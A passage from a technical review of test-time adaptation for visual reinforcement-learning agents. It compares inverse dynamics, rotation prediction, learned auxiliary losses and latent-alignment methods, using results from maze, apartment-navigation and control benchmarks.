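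With a brightness offset, $o = x + 0.3$, the agent stops at 0.7. The offset cancels in $z' - z$, so the prediction is still perfect, the gradient is zero and there is no update. Adding an adjustable offset to the encoder would not help, because it would cancel too. A real auxiliary head receives $z$ and $z'$ separately, so it could detect an offset if actions had different effects in different places, such as near a wall.

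**Friction halves each movement.** The image is normal, but $x' = x + a/2$. Without adaptation, the agent still reaches 1, covering half the remaining distance at each step. The inverse model predicts commands half as strong as the real ones. Updating $w$ to 2 brings the model's loss to zero, but the agent then stops at 0.5.

| Change | Auxiliary loss before update (per unit of mean squared action) | Weights free to change | Stops at, before update | Stops at, after update |
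|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light halves the image | 0.25 | $w$ | 2 | 1 |
| Light halves the image | 0.25 | $w$ and $v$ | 2 | 1.41 |
| Offset of 0.3 | 0 | $w$ | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Friction halves movement | 0.25 | $w$ | 1 | 0.5 |

This agent cannot distinguish the dim light from the friction. In both cases, a command $a$ changes the image by $a/2$, so if the first image is the same, the agent receives the same sequence of images and issues the same commands. But the right weight is $w = 2$ for the dim light and $w = 1$ for the friction. A loss computed only from images and actions therefore cannot lead to the right weight in both cases, unless the agent knows something more, such as where its episodes usually begin.

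The friction case is also a reason for caution about the claim that inverse dynamics lets an encoder compensate for changed physics, because it shows that a policy can get worse while the auxiliary loss falls. This does not always happen, since PAD's updates did improve its performance under changed dynamics in simulated pushing.

### What inverse dynamics can leave out

The imaginary agent has its goal built into the policy head, but the pushing robot has to read its goal from the image, and the inverse loss does not stop the encoder from dropping the red disc. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) formalize this problem in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* They call features sufficient if any two states with the same features also have the same optimal action. A stricter version, which guarantees that a standard learning algorithm can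 find the optimal policy, requires every action to have the same optimal value in both states.

Their inverse objective measures how much the next features reveal about the action once the current features are known:

$$I(A_t; Z_{t+k} \mid Z_t) = H(A_t \mid Z_t) - H(A_t \mid Z_t, Z_{t+k}) .$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $k$ is the number of steps between the two observations. Rakelly and colleagues prove that features can maximize this quantity without being sufficient. In their counterexample, two states require different actions to reach a reward, but the agent can identify every action even when the encoder gives both states the same features. A policy that uses these features earns half the optimal return. Making the features also predict the immediate reward does not help if that reward is the same in both states.

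Rakelly and colleagues then tested the idea in a game where a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 transitions from a random policy, froze them, and trained a policy on the resulting features. With the inverse objective, the policy learned more slowly and ended with a lower return, and the features predicted the fruit's position poorly. Coloured circles in the background widened the gap. The agent controls the paddle but not the fruit, so the fruit does not help identify the action. They give the example of a car whose encoder omits the colour of a traffic light for the same reason.

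One forward objective maximizes the information that the current features and action give about the next features. Features that maximize it are sufficient for every reward function. Constant features can minimize the squared forward loss, but they score zero on this objective because they contain no information. However, the objective retains everything predictable in the scene, including what is irrelevant to the task.

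PAD has an advantage over the frozen encoders in the fruit game because reward also shapes its features during training. A PAD agent that has learned to push a cube to a disc must represent the disc when deployment begins. Later updates could damage this information, since the weights that represent the disc may also represent the gripper. Hansen and colleagues do nothing explicit to prevent such drift. They conjecture that it does little harm because the updates continue an objective from joint training and do not teach the encoder a new task. That is plausible for small shifts, but no reward objective corrects any damage after deployment.

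In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) left out reward from the start and trained an encoder on the sum of a forward and an inverse loss. Their simplest test resembles the agent on a line, with a dot that moves across a white image by exactly the commanded displacement. Although the encoder could output 64 numbers, nearly all the variation in its features lay in two directions, which matched the dot's two coordinates. When they added another dot that moved at random, the features did not represent it. In a test with a triangle that moved and turned, the features represented its orientation only if the agent controlled the turning.

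The forward loss contributes to this filtering. A randomly moving dot makes the next features harder to predict, so the encoder lowers the forward loss by leaving the dot out of its features. PAD uses only the inverse loss, which does not penalize the encoder for including the dot.

An inverse-dynamics model's features capture objects that the agent can move better than targets it cannot influence. Ivashkov and colleagues tested such a model on a task in which the agent pushes a block, and trained small networks to recover physical quantities from the frozen features. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the networks scored 0.98 for the block's position but 0.88 for its orientation. They scored 0.99 for orientation with features from a rival method that shapes the features' overall distribution. The two methods planned about equally well on that task, but on a harder one with a cube, the inverse-dynamics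 model succeeded in 84% of trials and its rival in 59%. Leaving information out may therefore do little harm, or even help, when the task depends on what the agent controls.

Ivashkov and colleagues also acknowledge that different actions may produce the same visible change. A gripper pressed against a wall barely moves whether the command is strong or weak, so the command cannot be inferred from the images. They are also concerned that, in data from a narrow policy, something outside the agent's control may happen to vary with its actions and so enter the features. A deployed robot collects this kind of data because it follows one trained policy.

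*CF-JEPA* (2026) uses inverse dynamics to split the features into controllable and uncontrollable parts, and reports better robustness than with the standard inverse loss. The uncontrollable part could encode a target that the agent does not control, though the split does not identify which uncontrollable features the task needs.

An encoder trained on one-step inverse dynamics can confuse states even when the agent controls everything in them. *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (2022) gives the example of six states in a ring, with one action for each direction. The encoder can merge every state with the one opposite and still identify every action, because all the neighbouring pairs remain distinct. If only one state earns a reward, an agent using these features cannot tell it from the unrewarded state opposite. *Provable RL with Exogenous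 Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) proves that one-step models can also fail when both the environment and its starting state are deterministic.

Predicting an action from observations several steps apart can remove some of these ambiguities. But according to the review by Ivashkov and colleagues, the guarantees for such multi-step models require a finite number of states and actions, which excludes continuous control. They also note later counterexamples, including periodic environments in which no finite number of steps is enough.

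These failures may be uncommon in ordinary manipulation. *Inverse Dynamics Pretraining Learns Good Representations for Multitask Imitation* (2023) varied the number of steps on three simulated tasks (moving a point mass, picking and placing an object, and opening a door) and found little difference. However, those tasks had no irrelevant background changes, which are the kind of problem multi-step methods mainly address.

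In *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about encoders trained with a forward model and an auxiliary regression task in deterministic environments. If training brings both losses to zero, the encoder must give different features to any two observations that differ in their dynamics or their auxiliary value. The choice of auxiliary target therefore determines which distinctions the encoder must keep beyond those in the dynamics. The guarantee requires both losses to be exactly zero, and after a visual shift they usually are not.

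### Overfitting to the auxiliary task

If the shift is large, updating an encoder on even a closely related auxiliary task can make it worse at the main task. *TTT++* (Liu, Kothari et al., 2021) demonstrates this with points arranged in two interlocking crescents. The main task is to identify a point's crescent, and the auxiliary task is to predict which side of a separating line it lies on. A small network learned both with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then moved and rotated all the points and updated the encoder on the auxiliary task. In one case with a large shift, the updates moved the decision boundary further from its correct position. The encoder had learned to reduce the auxiliary loss by placing the points in regions of feature space that the main head classified wrongly.

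Their remedy is to store the mean and covariance of the training features and penalize departures from them at test time. In the same example, accuracy rose from 50% to 93%. Across 150 variations of the problem, both methods worked well after mild shifts, but ordinary test-time training got worse quickly as the shifts grew.

Liu and colleagues also calculate how closely the two tasks must be related. They assume that the proportions of the labels do not change, that the network solved both tasks perfectly in training, and that the test features match the training features overall and within each auxiliary class. Suppose there are two main classes and the auxiliary label identifies the right one with probability $p \ge 0.5$. The accuracy after adaptation is then at least $2p - 1$. If the encoder has overfitted so far that its features say nothing about the main class beyond the auxiliary label,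 the accuracy is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 .$$

For $p = 0.9$, these formulas give 80% and 82%. For $p = 0.75$, they give 50% and 62.5%, so a moderately related auxiliary task offers little protection. The results apply to classes and do not transfer directly to continuous actions. For a robot, the comparable danger is an encoder whose features reveal little beyond how the gripper moved.

Liu and colleagues show outright harm only in the synthetic problem; on real images, test-time training helped even without their safeguard. Ordinary test-time training with rotation reduced the average error on corrupted small photographs from 29.1% to 14.3%, although re-estimating the network's normalization statistics alone reached 15.7%. A stronger auxiliary task, which trains the encoder to recognize two altered copies of the same image, reached 10.7%, and adding the safeguard, feature matching, lowered that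 to 9.8%.

Feature matching could also help the agent on the line if it compares only the first image of each episode with its training experience and the agent's starting positions have not changed. The dim light halves the spread of the first features, so $w$ should be 2. The brightness offset raises their mean by 0.3, which an adjustable offset in the encoder could remove. Friction doesn't change the first features, so $w$ should stay at 1. All three corrections are right, including the two that inverse dynamics misses.

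Later images are less useful because the agent's movement hides the shift. The agent moves until its feature equals 1, whatever the light or offset. Once it stops, its features match those at the end of a successful training episode, even if it is in the wrong place.

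## Choosing the auxiliary loss: evidence from navigation

Whether an auxiliary step helps depends heavily on the auxiliary task, and the clearest evidence comes from navigation. Inverse dynamics gave modest gains on robot arms and simulated bodies but severely degraded maze-navigation policies. Rotation prediction improved the maze policies, though it had done little for motor control.

### The maze experiment

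Lomonaco, Culurciello and colleagues (2019), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning in 3D Non-stationary Environments*, built CRLMaze on an engine for the video game Doom. The agent sees the maze in first person and has three actions: turn left, turn right and move forward. It gains 100 points for each column it picks up and loses 200 for each lantern it touches. An episode lasts 1,000 game ticks, and the agent chooses an action every four ticks, so it makes about 250 decisions.

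Hansen and colleagues used this maze in 2020 to test PAD with discrete actions. They trained agents in a single version of the maze using advantage actor-critic (A2C), which learns from the agent's current experience without a replay buffer. The test mazes had new textures on the walls, floor or ceiling, or new lighting. The table gives average returns and standard errors over ten seeds. A random agent scores about −870.

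| Maze | A2C | Inverse dynamics, no updates | Inverse dynamics, PAD | Rotation, no updates | Rotation, PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training maze | 371 ± 198 | 585 ± 246 | −416 ± 135 | 729 ± 148 | 681 ± 99 |
| New walls | −380 ± 145 | −302 ± 150 | −428 ± 135 | −206 ± 166 | −74 ± 116 |
| New floor | −320 ± 167 | −47 ± 198 | −530 ± 106 | −294 ± 123 | −209 ± 94 |
| New ceiling | −171 ± 175 | 166 ± 215 | −508 ± 104 | 128 ± 196 | 281 ± 83 |
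| New lights | −30 ± 213 | 239 ± 270 | −460 ± 114 | −84 ± 53 | 312 ± 104 |

Updates on inverse dynamics lowered the return in all five mazes. Under new lighting, it fell from 239 to −460. In the training maze, where nothing had changed, it fell from 585 to −416, and the agent lost about two thirds of its lead over random behaviour. The adapted agents scored between −530 and −416 across the mazes, while the same agents without updates scored between −302 and 585. The damage therefore came from the updates and had little to do with the visual shift.

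Rotation prediction raised the average in all four changed mazes and lowered it by 48 points in the training maze. Only the gain under new lights, 396 points, is clearly larger than the noise. The other three gains, between 85 and 153 points, are each smaller than the standard error of the agents without updates, and the gain with the changed floor is also smaller than the standard error of the agents with updates.

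Rotation's advantage also shrinks when its adapted agents are compared with the other unadapted agents. Across the four changed mazes, the adapted rotation agents averaged 78, unadapted agents trained with inverse dynamics averaged 14, and plain A2C averaged −225. Training with inverse dynamics and skipping the test-time updates would therefore have scored only a little lower than adapting with rotation.

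Domain randomization did poorly here. Hansen and colleagues trained those agents on 56 combinations of textures for twice as many episodes, but the agents still scored −355 in the original maze.

### Does correlation explain the failure?

Hansen and colleagues conjecture that the auxiliary features, and so the gradients, must correlate sufficiently with the main task. They suggest that rotation prediction suits tasks that require scene understanding, and that inverse dynamics suits motor control.

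The scores without updates do not fit this explanation's claim that inverse dynamics taught the encoder features that were useless for navigation. Joint training with inverse dynamics beat plain A2C in every maze, although the standard errors are too large for any single comparison to be decisive. The harm appeared only when the agent took auxiliary steps without the reward objective.

The results in the unchanged maze are harder to explain. Hansen and colleagues attribute PAD's small effect in familiar scenes to the agent having already learned the auxiliary task there. That explanation fits motor control, where updates in the training scene lowered the average return on all nine tasks, but by only 1 to 25 points. It also fits rotation prediction in the maze, but it does not explain the 1,000-point drop with inverse dynamics.

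Such a drop in performance would require gradients that oppose the task or steps large enough for curvature to matter; weak correlation alone would not cause it.

One possible cause is the lack of varied actions in each deployment batch. During training, 20 parallel copies of the agent supply a mixture of actions. Each of PAD's deployment batches has a single target action, and an agent in a corridor may move forward many times in a row, so the network may learn to predict that action every time. Rotation prediction avoids this problem if each batch contains several rotations. However, the same kind of batch did little harm in motor control, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

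The discrete actions may matter too. Hansen and colleagues suggest that inverse dynamics is less effective with a few discrete actions because the prediction is too easy. This could explain why the encoder gains nothing from the updates, but it doesn't explain the damage, since a task the agent has mastered should produce small gradients.

A direct test of the correlation explanation would measure the inner product of the auxiliary and task gradients during adaptation. Hansen and colleagues did not report this, although the simulator supplies the rewards needed to estimate it. They also did not report how the auxiliary loss changed in the maze, how far the weights moved, or whether the damaged agents kept repeating one action. The explanation is still a conjecture, and the result in the training maze suggests it is incomplete.

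### The same failure in simulated apartments

An independent group found the same failure a year later. *RobustNav* (Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) tested PAD on agents that navigate to given coordinates in simulated apartments. The agents had a colour camera and a sensor that gave the goal's direction and distance. They could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees left or right, or stop. They succeeded if they stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal.

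Before evaluation, the adapted agents trained for about 166,000 steps in the target environment without reward. For comparison, the group fine-tuned other agents with reward for the same number of steps. All tests used apartments that the agents had not seen in training, with 1,100 episodes per condition.

| Success rate (%) | No auxiliary task | Inverse dynamics, no updates | Inverse dynamics, updated | Rotation, no updates | Rotation, updated | Fine-tuned with reward |
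|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 98.8 | 98.5 | 37.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | – |
| Narrower field of view | 42.5 | 45.7 | 32.9 | 45.0 | 50.6 | 72.9 |
| Defocus blur | 75.9 | 83.4 | 41.0 | 32.2 | 79.2 | 97.2 |
| Cracked lens | 82.1 | 72.7 | 57.9 | 67.1 | 60.4 | 96.5 |
| Spatter on the lens | 33.6 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 23.5 | 61.1 | 91.8 |

Inverse dynamics again hurt performance in every condition, including on clean images, where success fell from 98.5% to 37.3%. A PAD agent that gets worse also collects worse data, which could make later updates worse still. This feedback cannot explain the collapse in the apartments, because the original policy collected the adaptation data there.

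Freezing most of the encoder did not prevent the collapse either. The agents used a frozen image-recognition network, and the only trainable part of the encoder was two small convolutional layers that compressed the network's output for the policy.

Rotation prediction looks better, but its largest gain came mostly from repairing damage done by joint training. Under defocus blur, the updates raised success from 32.2% to 79.2%, but a plain agent, never trained on rotation, already reached 75.9%. The gain on spatter is more impressive because the adapted agent's 61.1% is also far above the plain agent's 33.6%. With the cracked lens, the updates lowered success, and the plain agent did much better than the rotation-trained agent with or without updates.

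Chattopadhyay and colleagues also trained agents on randomly cropped, shifted and recoloured images. Without adaptation, these agents beat the adapted rotation agents on three of the four corruptions, though they reached only 23.9% on spatter. The results do not include the variation between training runs, so small differences may not be reliable. The collapse with inverse dynamics is probably too large for this variation to explain.

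Unlike the motor-control agents, these agents and the maze agents choose from a few discrete actions, see through a moving first-person camera, and learn from current experience without a replay buffer. Neither study varied these factors separately.

### The opposite result in motor control

Hansen and colleagues compared inverse dynamics, rotation prediction and CURL as auxiliary tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, and inverse dynamics was the most consistent. CURL is a contrastive method that trains the encoder to give similar features to two random crops of the same observation and dissimilar features to crops of different observations. The averages below are for the nine control tasks with randomized colours.

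| Auxiliary task | Average return, no updates | Average return, PAD | Tasks improved by updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics | 489 | 532 | 9 of 9 |
| CURL | 444 | 458 | 5 of 9 |
| Rotation prediction | 412 | 409 | 4 of 9 |

The effect of CURL's updates ranged from a gain of 101 points on ball-in-cup to a loss of 103 on finger-spin. PAD's batch may be partly responsible, because it contains no different observations to contrast. Still, adapted CURL agents outscored adapted inverse-dynamics agents on walker-walk, cheetah and reacher. The difference on reacher was large (378 against 214), but most of it existed before adaptation.

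Hansen and colleagues say CURL and rotation prediction did worse because they use only observations, not actions. Rotation prediction may also be too easy to solve from the background. If the camera always shows the floor at the bottom, the encoder can recognize a rotated image without representing where the body's limbs are.

The group left the automatic choice of auxiliary task to future work. The choice is hard in practice because inverse dynamics looked good in the maze by every measure available before the updates began. Testing the updates in the training scene, where rewards are available, would have shown that it was a poor choice. But a task can pass this test and still fail after a shift. Rotation prediction lowered performance only slightly on clean images in the apartments, yet it did harm with a cracked lens.

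### Learning the auxiliary loss

Engineers can also train the auxiliary loss itself. *Learning to Learn How to Learn* (Wortsman, Ehsani and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method for this, self-adaptive visual navigation (SAVN), before PAD existed. The agent has to find an object, such as a microwave, in a simulated room. It succeeds if it signals that it has finished while the object is in view and within a metre.

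SAVN has a policy network with weights $\theta$ and a small loss network with weights $\phi$. The policy includes a memory, whose state summarizes what the agent has seen so far. The loss network takes the memory states and action probabilities from the last six steps, but no reward, and outputs a single number, $L_\phi$.

Training runs one loop inside another. In the inner loop, the agent takes a gradient step on the learned loss after every six actions:

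$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \alpha \nabla_{\theta_i} L_\phi(\theta_i).$$

Here $\theta_i$, which starts at $\theta$, is the copy of the policy weights for episode $i$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. Unlike PAD, which freezes the policy head, SAVN lets these steps change the policy's decisions directly.

The outer loop runs after the episodes end. It uses rewards to calculate the navigation loss $L_{\text{nav}}$ of the adapted policy, and then updates both the starting weights and the loss network:

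$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta_1 \sum_i \nabla_\theta L_{\text{nav}}(\theta_i), \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \beta_2 \sum_i \nabla_\phi L_{\text{nav}}(\theta_i).$$

The navigation loss depends on $\phi$ only through the inner steps. The loss network therefore improves only by producing gradients that make the agent navigate better. At deployment, $\phi$ stays fixed and only the inner loop runs.

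For a single small inner step, a first-order expansion shows the connection with the gradient condition:

$$L_{\text{nav}}(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_\phi) \approx L_{\text{nav}}(\theta) - \alpha\, \nabla L_\phi \cdot \nabla L_{\text{nav}} .$$

Minimizing the right-hand side increases the inner product, which must be positive for an auxiliary step to help. PAD's joint training minimizes both losses but has no term that aligns their gradients.

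In 1,000 test episodes in new rooms, SAVN succeeded 40.9% of the time and an agent without adaptation succeeded 33.0% of the time, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 3.5 points over five training runs. Wortsman and colleagues also tried two hand-written losses in the same inner loop. One, which penalizes repeating an action when the view has not changed, reached 39.5%. The other, which trains the agent to predict which actions will fail, for instance because of a collision, reached 38.1%.

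The learned loss was only 1.3 points better than the best hand-written one, which is within the variation between runs. Most of the improvement seems to come from preparing the policy for its inner steps. Adding the failure-prediction loss to ordinary training, without an inner loop, gave 34.8%, about three points less than with one.

This preparation required 80 training rooms with rewards. It also took a lot of computation, because the outer gradients pass through the inner steps and so require second derivatives. That computation limited Wortsman and colleagues to four inner steps, which cover 24 actions, and success was still rising at that limit.

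The test rooms also came from the same simulator as the training rooms, and the images were not corrupted. The learned loss might fail in fog or with a dirty lens, since a visual shift would alter the memory states that form its input. Engineers could add such images to the training tasks, but they would have to guess the shift in advance, as they do with domain randomization.

### Recent work on corrupted images

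Recent navigation research has mostly used adaptation methods other than auxiliary self-supervised tasks. *Turning Adaptation into Assets* (2026) sorts navigation methods into two main groups, those that reduce the policy's uncertainty and those that obtain rewards from people or large pretrained models. It discusses auxiliary self-supervised tasks under test-time adaptation in general, but not in either navigation group.

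Some methods adapt without gradient steps. In *Seeing Through Uncertainty* (2024, revised 2026), Piriyajitakonkij, Yadav and colleagues start with an agent that succeeds in 98% of episodes with clean images but fails in dim light. Their system rescales the encoder's features using the mean and variance of the current image. A decoder, trained earlier to reconstruct clean frames, then turns these features into a cleaner image. The encoder processes that image with its original settings, and the frozen policy acts on the result.

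The rescaling brought features closer to their clean distribution for seven of eight corruptions. A measure of this distance fell from 139.9 to 23.2 in rain but stayed at about 20.6 under motion blur. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues report better navigation than with five earlier adaptation methods. A poor auxiliary gradient cannot damage the policy or the decoder, because neither ever changes.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *FlowDec*, also leave the policy unchanged, partly because they think updating large models on single images is likely to make them forget what they have learned. They use a generative model to restore corrupted images before passing them to an agent that follows written instructions. This raised success rates on two benchmarks by 25.3% and 9.4% in relative terms.

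FlowDec uses the link between actions and images without training on it during deployment. For each action, it stores the typical difference between the compressed versions of successive clean images. If the difference between two restored frames is unusual for the action the agent took, FlowDec restores the current frame again using information from the previous one, and blends the two versions if the second fits the action better. An inverse dynamics model relies on the same link, but an error in FlowDec changes only the restored image, not the policy's weights.

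A compromise is to update a small added component. *Credit-Guided Policy Improvement for Test-time Adaptive Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) freezes the main network and adapts only a module that adjusts how the network ranks possible actions.

Current agents differ in how much they need adaptation. *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on corrupted images. In dim, noisy light, the success rates of two agents that rely on colour images alone fell by about 30 percentage points. Another agent, which builds a map from depth readings and uses a pretrained vision-language model, kept an average of 94% of its clean success rate across corruptions. The study's four remedies do not include self-supervised updates during deployment, so the study does not show whether rotation prediction would help today's agents.

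*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) adapts networks that plan a car's path from camera images, using the car's observed motion as feedback. Across six models in severe fog, adaptation recovered 57.6% of the lost path accuracy but reversed only 23.3% of the increase in collisions. With changed brightness, the figures were 24.7% and 32.2%. Path accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much safety an update restores.

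## Matching deployment images to the agent's training experience

PAD's inverse loss ties the features to the agent's actions, but it doesn't keep them close to the features the policy head was trained on. Invariance through Latent Alignment (ILA), proposed by Yoneda and colleagues in 2021, reduces this distance directly. It trains the encoder until its features in the new scene have the same distribution as the features it produced in the training scene. The policy head stays frozen, as in PAD.

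### How latent alignment works

ILA collects data in both scenes with a policy that ignores the images. As Yoneda (2024), in *Generative Modeling Perspective for Control and Reasoning in Robotics*, specifies, this policy picks every action uniformly at random. The procedure runs as follows:

1. The agent acts at random in the training scene and stores triples $(z_t, a_t, z_{t+1})$ of features, action and next features. The buffer can hold a million of them and contains no images.
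2. A forward dynamics model $C_{\text{fwd}}$ and an inverse dynamics model $C_{\text{inv}}$ train on the stored triples for 100,000 steps. Their weights then stay fixed.
3. The agent acts at random in the new scene and records images and actions.
4. The encoder $F$ trains on these recordings together with a discriminator $D$, a network that learns to distinguish new features from stored ones.
5. The original policy head goes back to work with the adapted encoder.

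In the earlier example of an imaginary agent on a line, the agent's own movement hid the visual shift. Random actions solve this problem because they do not depend on the image. The agent visits the same range of positions in dim light as in training, so the dim light halves the spread of its features. Doubling the encoder's weight correctly restores the spread.

The discriminator gives each feature vector a score. With $\mathcal{B}$ for the stored features, the adversarial loss is

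$$J_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{B}}\big[D(z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{o}\big[1 - D(F(o))\big],$$

where $o$ is an image from the new scene. The discriminator's updates raise this quantity by giving stored features high scores and new features low ones. The encoder's updates lower it by changing the new features so that they score higher. If there is a limit on how steeply $D$ can vary, the largest gap it can open between the two average scores is proportional to the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance that the new features would have to move to reproduce the stored distribution.

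The discriminator sees one feature vector at a time, so it cannot detect features that are individually plausible but follow each other in the wrong order. A second loss, dynamics consistency, covers the transitions:

$$J_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\lVert C_{\text{fwd}}(F(o_t), a_t) - F(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2 + \lVert C_{\text{inv}}(F(o_t), F(o_{t+1})) - a_t \rVert^2\Big].$$

Only the encoder can reduce this loss, because both dynamics models are fixed. The complete objective gives the two losses equal weight:

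$$\min_F \Big[\max_D J_{\text{adv}} + J_{\text{dyn}}\Big].$$

Unlike PAD, ILA does not change the original training, so it works with any agent whose network divides into an encoder and a head. It also does not need paired images, which show the same physical state in both scenes.

### Returns with new backgrounds, and a test on an arm

Yoneda and colleagues applied ILA to three kinds of agent in their modified version of the Distracting Control Suite. One was SVEA, which trains on both ordinary and altered images. The table gives SVEA's returns and their standard deviations with new backgrounds at full intensity.

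| Task | Training scene | New background, zero-shot | New background, ILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup, catch | 1007 ± 4 | 490 ± 376 | 987 ± 27 |
| Cartpole, balance | 996 ± 21 | 446 ± 330 | 627 ± 258 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 892 ± 15 | 269 ± 365 | 612 ± 213 |
| Cheetah, run | 448 ± 105 | 317 ± 137 | 378 ± 55 |
| Finger, spin | 1000 ± 37 | 391 ± 467 | 943 ± 54 |
| Finger, turn (easy) | 539 ± 317 | 278 ± 180 | 491 ± 343 |
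| Reacher, easy | 812 ± 293 | 75 ± 77 | 624 ± 305 |
| Walker, stand | 1006 ± 4 | 917 ± 138 | 999 ± 12 |
| Walker, walk | 964 ± 34 | 866 ± 45 | 924 ± 45 |

The average over the nine tasks fell from 852 to 450 when the background changed, and ILA brought it back to 732. That is 70% of the lost return. (A few scores slightly exceed the suite's maximum of 1,000, so differences of a few points mean little.)

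On finger-spin, the standard deviation of 467 before adaptation is close to the largest possible for an average of 391, so most runs must have either failed or succeeded almost completely. After ILA, the average was 943 and the standard deviation only 54, so the method made the failing runs succeed.

The other two agents recovered less. The return of DrQ-v2, which trains on randomly shifted images, rose from 226 to 595, regaining half of its loss. Plain SAC rose from 214 to 311, regaining about a third of its loss. Across the three agents and nine tasks, the return rose in 26 of 27 cases, and it fell by 17 points for SAC on finger-turn. ILA therefore adds to the benefit of training on altered images but does not replace it.

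How much ILA helps also depends on the kind of visual change. For DrQ-v2, ILA recovered about 40% of the return lost to new colours but only 12% of that lost to a moved camera.

The physical test used an SVEA policy that had learned in simulation to reach for a red disc. Without adaptation, the UR-5 arm kept moving to the edge of the table and succeeded in 3 of 20 episodes. After random movements on the real table and alignment with ILA, it succeeded in about 90% of 20 episodes. Chance cannot explain this gap. The task was forgiving, though, since the gripper moved in only two directions and an episode counted as a success if its tip overlapped the disc in the camera image. The test included no other adaptation method.

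### The re-test of PAD

To compare their method with PAD, Yoneda and colleagues trained SAC agents jointly with inverse dynamics and adapted them with each method. These agents had an average return of 835 in the training scene. The table gives their average returns over nine tasks after each change at full intensity.

| Change | Zero-shot | PAD | ILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 213 | 279 | 425 |
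| Colours | 230 | 271 | 402 |
| Camera position | 319 | 326 | 412 |

PAD recovered 11% of the return lost to new backgrounds, and ILA recovered 34%. When the camera was moved, PAD had almost no effect. Yoneda and colleagues suspect that the large visual changes pushed the features far from their training distribution, and that PAD's inverse loss does nothing to bring them back. The brightness offset that the agent on a line could not detect is a simple example of a shift that the inverse loss does not correct.

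However, the two methods learn from different data. PAD learns only from the latest transition during the task. ILA has a large store of features from the training scene, and it also gathers random experience in the new scene and adapts to it before the evaluation starts. Some of ILA's advantage could come from this additional data. Collecting the random experience on a real robot also takes time, and someone has to make sure the arm can move at random without damaging anything.

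### Dynamics consistency on its own did harm

Yoneda and colleagues then removed each loss in turn, with DrQ-v2 as the starting agent.

| Change | Zero-shot | Both losses | Adversarial loss only | Dynamics consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 228 | 602 | 615 | 176 |
| Colours | 234 | 536 | 534 | 117 |
| Camera position | 345 | 417 | 407 | 208 |

The adversarial loss alone did as well as the complete method. Dynamics consistency alone did worse than no adaptation, halving the return with new colours and lowering it in 23 of the 27 combinations of task and visual change. The effect was worst for the cheetah, whose return fell from 98 to 12 with new backgrounds and from 193 to 4 with new colours.

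This result is also relevant to the comparison with PAD. The agents that used only dynamics consistency got worse, even though they had the same stored features and random data as the agents that used ILA. More data would therefore not necessarily have helped a loss based on dynamics. However, this test does not replace testing PAD with the additional data, because DrQ-v2 had not trained on inverse dynamics and the dynamics models were fixed.

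The researchers explain that the dynamics models learned only from features of the training scene, so after a large visual shift, the encoder's outputs lie far from the features those models were trained on. Their predictions there are unreliable, and so are the gradients they pass back to the encoder. In his thesis, Yoneda states the condition more firmly than the original paper does, writing that dynamics consistency helps only when the two distributions are already reasonably close.

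The loss may have another weakness. Freezing the forward model prevents it from learning to output a constant, but the encoder can still move all its features to a region where the model predicts little change, which makes the forward error small whatever the agent does. The inverse error should counteract this, but it is a sum over a few action values, while the forward error is a sum over 100 features. Nobody has reported whether this happened. The cheetah's near-zero returns are consistent with it, but also with the researchers' explanation.

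More surprisingly, dynamics consistency added nothing when the discriminator was present. Removing only the forward model or only the inverse model also changed the average by less than 25 points with new backgrounds or colours. Yoneda and colleagues suggest that the visual changes may have left the transitions between features largely intact, leaving little for this loss to correct.

They also report that the return does not improve steadily with further updates, and they leave finding a method that guarantees steady improvement to future work. This is a practical problem in deployment, where the return is not available to show when to stop updating. The adversarial loss is a poor guide because the discriminator keeps changing too, so a lower loss may mean either that the features have improved or that the discriminator has got worse.

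### Correcting the image instead of the encoder

*Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Ying and colleagues, 2025) applies distribution matching to the images themselves. Its method, SCMA, leaves the whole policy unchanged, including the encoder. It places a denoising model in front of the policy to turn each cluttered image into an estimate of what the camera would have recorded in the training scene. The denoising model learns during deployment, alongside a noisy model that performs the reverse conversion and is needed only for training.

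The learning signal comes from a world model, which engineers train in the original scene before deployment and then freeze. From a sequence of images and actions, it infers the underlying state at each step and reconstructs the image that should go with it. Write $o^n_t$ for the cluttered image, $\hat o_t$ for the denoised one and $s_t$ for the inferred state. The first loss is

$$L_{\text{sc}} = -\log p_{\text{wm}}(\hat o_t \mid s_{\le t}, a_{<t}),$$

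which is low when the world model can reproduce the denoised image. A world model that has seen only clean scenes cannot reproduce a street behind a walking figure, so any street left in the image raises the loss.

By itself this loss has a trivial solution, much like the forward loss with constant features. The denoising model could output a clean, plausible sequence that has nothing to do with the camera's input. The noisy model supplies a second loss to prevent this:

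$$L_{\text{n}} = -\log q(o^n_t \mid \hat o_t).$$

The loss is low only if the noisy model can rebuild the cluttered image from the denoised one. A denoised image that showed a different pose would not contain the information needed to do this.

The theory behind the two losses assumes that every clean image has exactly one cluttered version, which no other clean image shares. A video background violates the first assumption because the same pose can appear in front of different frames. A grey rectangle over part of the image can violate the second by hiding the limb that distinguishes two poses. The method still worked in both cases when it had rewards, so the assumptions are not strictly necessary in practice.

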